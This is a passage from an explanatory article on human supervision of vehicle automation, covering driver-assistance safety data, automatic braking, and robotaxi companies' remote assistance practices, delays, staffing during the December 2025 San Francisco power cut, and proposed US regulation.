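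Selection, shift limits and a second crew member depend on an employer, so they carry over well to test drivers but poorly to car owners. Discipline carries over to owners in part. Tesla's one-week suspension of driver assistance resembles taking an operator off duty, but it begins only after repeated lapses, and the owner may still drive the same car with less help.

Signal injection would be particularly hard to use on the road. An artificial submarine on a sonar screen takes up some of the operator's time, while an artificial pedestrian could make a driver swerve into real traffic. A car could safely test whether a driver responds to a light on the dashboard, but drivers might learn to watch for the light.

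The most useful transfer may be the way of diagnosing failures, since a driver who misunderstands the automation may look attentive to a camera.

### Cars that brake without the driver

Automatic emergency braking uses the same strategy as Auto GCAS. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, has found that cars with automatic braking and collision warnings have about half as many front-to-rear crashes as similar cars without them. The systems help partly because they work even if the driver hasn't been paying attention.

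The limits of automatic braking matter most when an inattentive driver needs it. The Fords in San Antonio and Philadelphia both had automatic braking, but neither braked before the impact. The NTSB judged that the systems probably could not handle a stationary vehicle approached at highway speed at night. A new federal braking standard covers such situations. Ford also let drivers switch off automatic braking while using BlueCruise, when they were most likely to need it as a backup.

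Toyota's Guardian is a more ambitious version of the idea. The driver stays in charge, and the software continuously blends its own steering and braking with theirs to keep the car within safe limits. Toyota presented Guardian in 2019 and compared it to modern fighter jets, in which the pilot moves the stick and a computer translates that command into movements the aircraft can safely make.

That comparison is evidence that military fly-by-wire controls inspired Guardian, but not that Auto GCAS did. It also doesn't show that Guardian works as well on roads, where the safe limits depend partly on what pedestrians and other drivers do next. It is not publicly known how much Guardian would reduce crashes.

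Other links between cars and earlier work on automation are better documented. DARPA money supported DaimlerChrysler's research on drivers' brain activity. Uber hired an aviation safety specialist to introduce the kind of safety management system airlines use. The NTSB based its account of complacency on research by Parasuraman and others on pilots and air traffic controllers. Much of this came from civil aviation, so not all of it is military.

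People are also distracted in ordinary cars, as supporters of Level 2 assistance can fairly point out. Suppose unassisted drivers are looking away when 10 percent of hazards appear, and assisted drivers when 30 percent do. Suppose also that drivers who are looking always react in time and those looking away never do. Both groups then crash in 10 percent of hazards if the assisted car handles two-thirds of those its driver misses. Assisted drivers crash in 6 percent if the car handles 80 percent of the missed hazards, and in 15 percent if it handles half.

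The available crash data don't clearly show a safety benefit from Level 2. According to the NTSB, a 2024 IIHS study compared Nissan and BMW cars that had Level 2 systems with the same or similar models with only crash-avoidance features such as automatic braking. After allowing for differences such as headlights and visibility, it found no lower crash rate with Level 2. Buyers of those models could get the safety benefit from automatic braking without handing over the steering. The cars dated from 2013 to 2019, so newer systems with better sensors and eye tracking might do better.

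## Robotaxis supervised from a distance: the drone comparison

Drivers of partly automated cars have to watch the road but often don't. Robotaxis have no driver, but the companies that run them employ people to help the cars from a distance, sometimes from another continent.

Most of these people give remote assistance, which means they advise a vehicle that still drives itself. *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous* (Andrew Miller, 2026) gives the example of roadworks where some of the cones have fallen over and the car can't tell which lane is closed. The car slows down or stops and sends its camera and sensor data to an agent, who replies that the left lane is open. The car checks that answer against its own sensor data, then either drives on or rejects the advice. In teleoperation, the agent would steer and brake the car through the cones.

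Mary Cummings, who ran the MIT drone experiment and now teaches at George Mason University, argued in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum in 2026 that robotaxi companies are repeating the military's early mistakes with drones. Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones* (2026) summarises the five areas she covers: communication delay, badly designed controls, workload, training, and planning for emergencies.

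Cummings had already warned against remotely driven cars (teleoperation) in an interview with the Carnegie Council (2021), where she compared remote control to an extension cord. Her newer argument also covers remote assistance, and some of the drone lessons apply to remote assistance better than others.

### What the companies disclosed

Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, publicly described its remote assistance in 2024, but the industry had released few figures. On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward Markey (2026) asked seven companies for details. All seven replied, including Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks. The table combines their letters with follow-up answers published in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

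| Company | Where remote staff work | One-way delay (milliseconds) | Can they drive the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | Median 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad | No, apart from an emergency tool |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Not given | Yes, at up to 10 mph, as a last resort |
| Zoox | United States | Worst case 333 | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100 to 140; worst case 500 | No |
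| Motional | Nevada | 300 to the agent, 80 back | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 | No |
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given | No |

Tesla is the only one of the seven companies that allows teleoperation in service. Its agents may take control only from a standstill, after everything else has failed, to move a car out of a bad position. Waymo has a tool that can prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but as of February it had never used the tool outside training.

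Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. About half of its agents work in the Philippines. A more senior team, all in the United States, handles collisions, the police and towing.

Waymo's figures make it implausible that people are secretly driving its cars. The fleet covers about four million miles a week, or roughly 24,000 an hour. If the cars average 20 miles an hour, about 1,200 are moving at any moment, or 17 for each remote agent.

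All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles ask for help. Waymo called the number a trade secret, but said that requests per mile had fallen and that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. The staffing figures give only a loose upper limit on the rate. If each request took an agent 30 seconds, 70 agents could answer one request for every three miles the fleet drives.

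Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 but only about 6 percent by 2026. Because these figures are shares of all remote interactions, they show that the cars got better at passing such obstacles relative to everything else, but not how much less help they needed overall.

### Does delay matter if the car is driving?

Signal delays kept Predator crews in Nevada from landing their own aircraft. Cummings considers this similar to a case reported by Axios, in which a Waymo agent told a robotaxi to turn left because the traffic light looked yellow on the video, when it had already turned red. Cummings thinks it would help to move agents in the Philippines closer to the cars.

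Waymo replies that the route a signal takes through the network matters more than physical distance, and that its two American centres have the same delay even though they are more than 1,000 miles apart. Markey's office points out that the delay from the Philippines is two-thirds longer. Both statements are correct, but the difference is only a tenth of a second each way, which is small compared with the average time to get an answer, which Waymo gives in its letter as "a matter of seconds".

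Suppose a yellow light lasts four seconds. An agent first looks at a random moment while the light appears yellow on the screen, and takes three seconds to answer. By the time the instruction reaches the car, the light will have turned red about 88 percent of the time if the agent is in the Philippines, and about 83 percent if the agent is in the United States. If the agent in the Philippines answered in one second, the figure would be 38 percent. Moving the agents to the United States would help much less than faster answers would, but neither would make the instruction safe, so the car has to check the light itself when it turns.

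Teleoperation is more sensitive to delay because the person has to correct the steering continuously. In *Driving Through the Network*, Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer (2026) had 25 people remotely drive a simulated car in situations that an automated car might not be able to handle, including construction sites, pedestrians and a faulty railway crossing. The researchers added 100 or 300 milliseconds of delay and used two levels of video quality. Each person also drove once with no added delay and the best video quality.

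Longer delays and poorer video each increased the drivers' workload, but affected their driving only modestly. With 300 milliseconds of added delay, people drove at practically the same speed as in the best condition when they had the better of the two pictures, but not when they had the worse one. A company with a slow connection might therefore benefit from protecting video quality, though driving at the same speed doesn't necessarily mean driving as safely. The simulator had a delay of about 413 milliseconds before the researchers added any, so even the best condition had a longer delay than most of the connections in the table.

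In an earlier experiment that Trautmannsheimer and colleagues describe, Stefan Neumeier's team found that a delay of 150 milliseconds did not significantly impair remote driving. At 300 milliseconds, people drove clearly worse in complicated situations but often coped in simple or slow ones. These results support Tesla's speed limit. In 300 milliseconds, a car travels about 1.3 metres at 10 miles an hour and 6 metres at 45.

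Markey's office cites the same experiment as evidence that a delay of 300 milliseconds can be dangerous, but acknowledges that no research has established how long a delay must be to make remote assistance dangerous. The delay would probably have to be much longer for a car that brakes by itself and usually requests help while stopped or moving slowly.

### Can the car reject bad advice?

The companies reply to the drone comparison mainly by arguing that the car remains responsible for driving. They say the system can tolerate late or wrong advice from an agent because the car won't act on advice that is unsafe. Waymo has published a video in which a car waits before taking the path an agent suggested because a cyclist is about to ride into that path.

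This protection failed at least once. According to Markey's office, the NTSB found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. It is not publicly known whether the agent was abroad or whether delay played a part.

A car can detect without help that a cyclist will block its path. But it requests advice when its software can't interpret a situation, which is also when it is least able to detect that the advice is wrong. If the software can't determine whether a bus's stop sign applies, checking the remote agent's answer against its own assessment provides little protection.

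Like a drone crew that takes over mid-mission, a remote agent joins a scene without having seen what led up to it, but the agent has to answer within seconds. Waymo scores its agents on both speed and accuracy. At Motional, the car often proposes a plan for the agent to approve. After hundreds of sensible proposals, an agent may start approving them by habit, as Patriot crews did with the computer's recommendations. The companies could test for this with a form of signal injection, inserting recorded scenes with flawed proposals into the queue and counting how many the agents reject. This would be safe because no real car would act on the answers.

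In *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*, Philip Koopman objects to the companies' use of the word "responsible", which he thinks wrongly implies that remote staff have no responsibility for safety. His earlier essay, *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, calls them drivers "in a practical sense". Miller argues that remote assistance is a sign of good design, because a car that requests help is safer than one that guesses. They disagree less than it seems, since a remote agent who gives advice isn't steering, but the advice can still cause the car to break the law or hit someone.

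Waymo's crash record is somewhat reassuring. The company reports that over 127 million miles, its cars had 90 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers had in the same areas. That record includes any crashes to which remote staff contributed, so if Waymo's comparison is fair, their mistakes have evidently not cancelled out the cars' advantage. But it doesn't include mistakes that cause no crash, such as wrongly passing a school bus or blocking a junction.

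Koopman also points out that a robotaxi must detect when it needs help. Unlike a Predator's sensor operator, a Waymo agent does no monitoring until a car sends a request, which removes most of the opportunity for a vigilance decrement. But if a car misclassifies a situation with high confidence, it may not send a request, and no human is likely to notice the error in time.

### Controls that confuse the operator

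Cummings's lesson about controls fits teleoperation better than assistance. Axios mentions a drone crew that shut down the engine when it meant to launch a missile. Some companies now use ordinary video-game controllers to operate driverless shuttles, and Cummings believes mode confusion contributed to a recent shuttle crash in Orlando, Florida. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), she describes the same problem from her time as a Navy pilot: "You’re not sure who’s in control".

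A remote assistant never takes over the steering, so there is no transfer of control to lose track of. Tesla's agents can take over, though only after the software verifies the quality of the connection and the condition of the car. Those checks would catch a bad connection but would not help an agent who thought the car was still driving itself. Avoiding that mistake depends on what the agent's screen shows, which Tesla has not described publicly.

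### How one staffing plan causes both boredom and overload

If a company has 1,000 cars and each needs two minutes of help every ten hours, the fleet needs 2,000 minutes of help every 600 minutes. That would occupy about 3.3 people on average.

Four agents could handle the requests if they came at even intervals, but they won't. If the cars get into difficulty independently of one another, ten agents can immediately answer all but about one request in 400. Each agent is then busy for a third of the shift. The company saves a great deal of labour because cars that need help at different times can share the same few agents.

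Now suppose a storm or power cut causes 10 percent of the cars, a hundred in all, to request help at once.

| | 10 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an ordinary shift spent helping cars | 33% | 3% |
| Wait for the last of the 100 cars | 18 minutes | None |

With ten agents, the wait would actually be longer, because new requests keep arriving from the other cars. Clearing the backlog would take about half an hour. With a hundred agents there would be no backlog, but on an ordinary day each would have about two minutes of work an hour. That is nearly as little as participants had in the MIT drone simulation, where they were often distracted.

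Adding agents shortens the queues in an emergency but lengthens the idle periods. Companies can't avoid both problems by choosing a number between ten and a hundred, because the cars seldom need help, but sometimes many need it at once for the same reason.

Boredom is less dangerous in robotaxi support than in a drone control station, because an incoming request can alert a distracted agent. A bored agent could still respond more slowly, and agents who handle few requests get little practice. The companies have other ways to prepare for a surge in requests. Waymo shares its agents among several cities, which helps if only one city has a problem. Zoox monitors how busy its staff are, and can call in more people or take cars off the road.

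### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a power cut affected almost a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's robotaxi services, describes what its cars did.

The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes also send an agent a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the reply. On an ordinary day, agents usually replied promptly, so this caused little trouble. During the power cut, however, many cars sent requests, from junctions across the affected area.

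| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first traffic lights go dark; the cars cope |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own depots have lost power |
| About 17:00 | Requests far exceed the usual number, and agents take longer to answer |
| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends the service |

Between noon and 23:00, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. If a tenth of them had requested help at the same moment, Waymo would have needed more agents than the 70 or so it had on duty worldwide two months later.

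The cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. In over 96 percent of cases they eventually drove on by themselves, and staff or others had to retrieve the rest. Waymo knows of two cars that emergency workers moved. It points out that some of the stops had ordinary causes such as congestion, but without a count from a normal day, nobody outside the company can tell how many. The filing doesn't give the length of the longest stops either, although the commission asked for it.

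This is the best evidence for Cummings's lesson about emergency planning, but drone designers had prepared for a different failure. Many military drones fly to a safe area or land if they lose contact with their crew. Waymo's cars are similarly designed to find a safe place and pull over if they lose their connection. In San Francisco, the cars that waited at junctions were still connected, but the agents they needed were busy.

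The outage also qualifies the claim that the cars don't depend on remote staff. The cars could avoid collisions without an agent, but some needed one to keep moving, and a car stopped in a junction can delay an ambulance. Aurora's written rules address this more directly by requiring a truck to remain safe if nobody answers its request for any reason, for example by pulling off the motorway. Aurora's trucks have not publicly faced an outage like San Francisco's, so it's unclear how well the rule would work when hundreds of vehicles need somewhere to stop.

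More agents might have helped, and there was time to call them in, since the surge came about five hours after the first lights failed. Waymo has instead focused on noticing the problem earlier and reducing requests. A sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights now triggers an internal alert. Staff can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. These changes don't require a hundred people to sit idle, and they address the shared cause of the requests directly. They are specific to power cuts, though, and a flood or an earthquake could lead cars to send requests about something else.

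### The agents in the Philippines

At a Senate hearing on 4 February 2026, Markey asked Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, about its remote staff, and Peña said some worked in the Philippines. Markey called this "completely unacceptable". Less than two weeks later, a Republican congressman, Buddy Carter (2026), asked the Transportation Department to investigate the use of foreign staff.

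Markey's office objects partly to the agents' qualifications, arguing that anyone who influences a car on American roads should have passed an American driving test. Waymo's agents in the Philippines need a local driving licence, not an American one. The other companies require a US licence, although Motional makes an exception for a few people who can't get one because of a disability.

A licence test measures some skills an assistant never uses, such as parking, and barely tests whether they can interpret an unfamiliar scene through a camera. Waymo's own requirements fit the job better. Agents train on recordings of real events and must pass a separate test for each kind of request. They recertify every six months, and if they make a mistake, Waymo immediately suspends their certification until they retrain. Waymo also says it teaches the overseas agents local road rules. The school bus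 incident shows why those rules matter, but Waymo could test agents on them without requiring a US licence.

The armed forces also learned that good training doesn't protect operators from the effects of fatigue. The companies' work schedules differ a great deal. May Mobility requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, plus lunch. Aurora uses 12-hour day and night shifts, which researchers had advised an Air Force drone unit to abandon. But Aurora's staff leave their desks for breaks and can report fatigue without punishment, and answering occasional requests may be less tiring than watching a video feed. None of the companies has published error rates by hour of the shift, which would show whether 12 hours is too long.

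Moving the jobs to the United States would shorten the delay slightly and make it easier for American regulators to inspect the work and hold people accountable. Markey's office also worries about cybersecurity and foreign data laws. Those may be better reasons to move the jobs than reducing the delay. Moving them would not have prevented the queue in San Francisco unless Waymo had also hired more people.

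### Rules for remote staff

The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance. California has some requirements for remote agents, although Axios' summary of Cummings's argument says that no regulations govern their qualifications. Zoox says its training meets requirements set by the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, and Nuro says the department reviews its California-based assistants before adding them to its permits. NHTSA's exemption for Zoox's unusual vehicles also comes with conditions on training and reporting.

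Otherwise the companies rely on voluntary guidance. An industry group published a best practice for remote assistance in 2023, and Waymo hired the certification company TÜV SÜD to check whether its programme complied. The auditors spent several days at one of the centres and confirmed that Waymo followed the guidance. Waymo announced the result in November 2025, a month before the power cut, so following the guidance evidently did not prevent the overload.

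On 31 March 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he had asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's practices and was preparing a bill. The bill would set standards for where remote staff work, how long signals may take to reach them and what qualifications they need, and require companies to report more about their operations.

The reporting rules could be the most useful part. If companies had to publish how often their cars request help and how long they wait for an answer, regulators could compare an ordinary day with an emergency and check whether the cars are becoming more independent. A limit on signal delay would be easy to enforce, but that delay is only a fraction of a second in a response that takes several seconds. The announcement does not mention a rule on what a car must do when every agent is busy. Before a company expands, regulators could test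 this situation by simulating a few hundred requests at once and measuring how many cars get out of the way without an answer.
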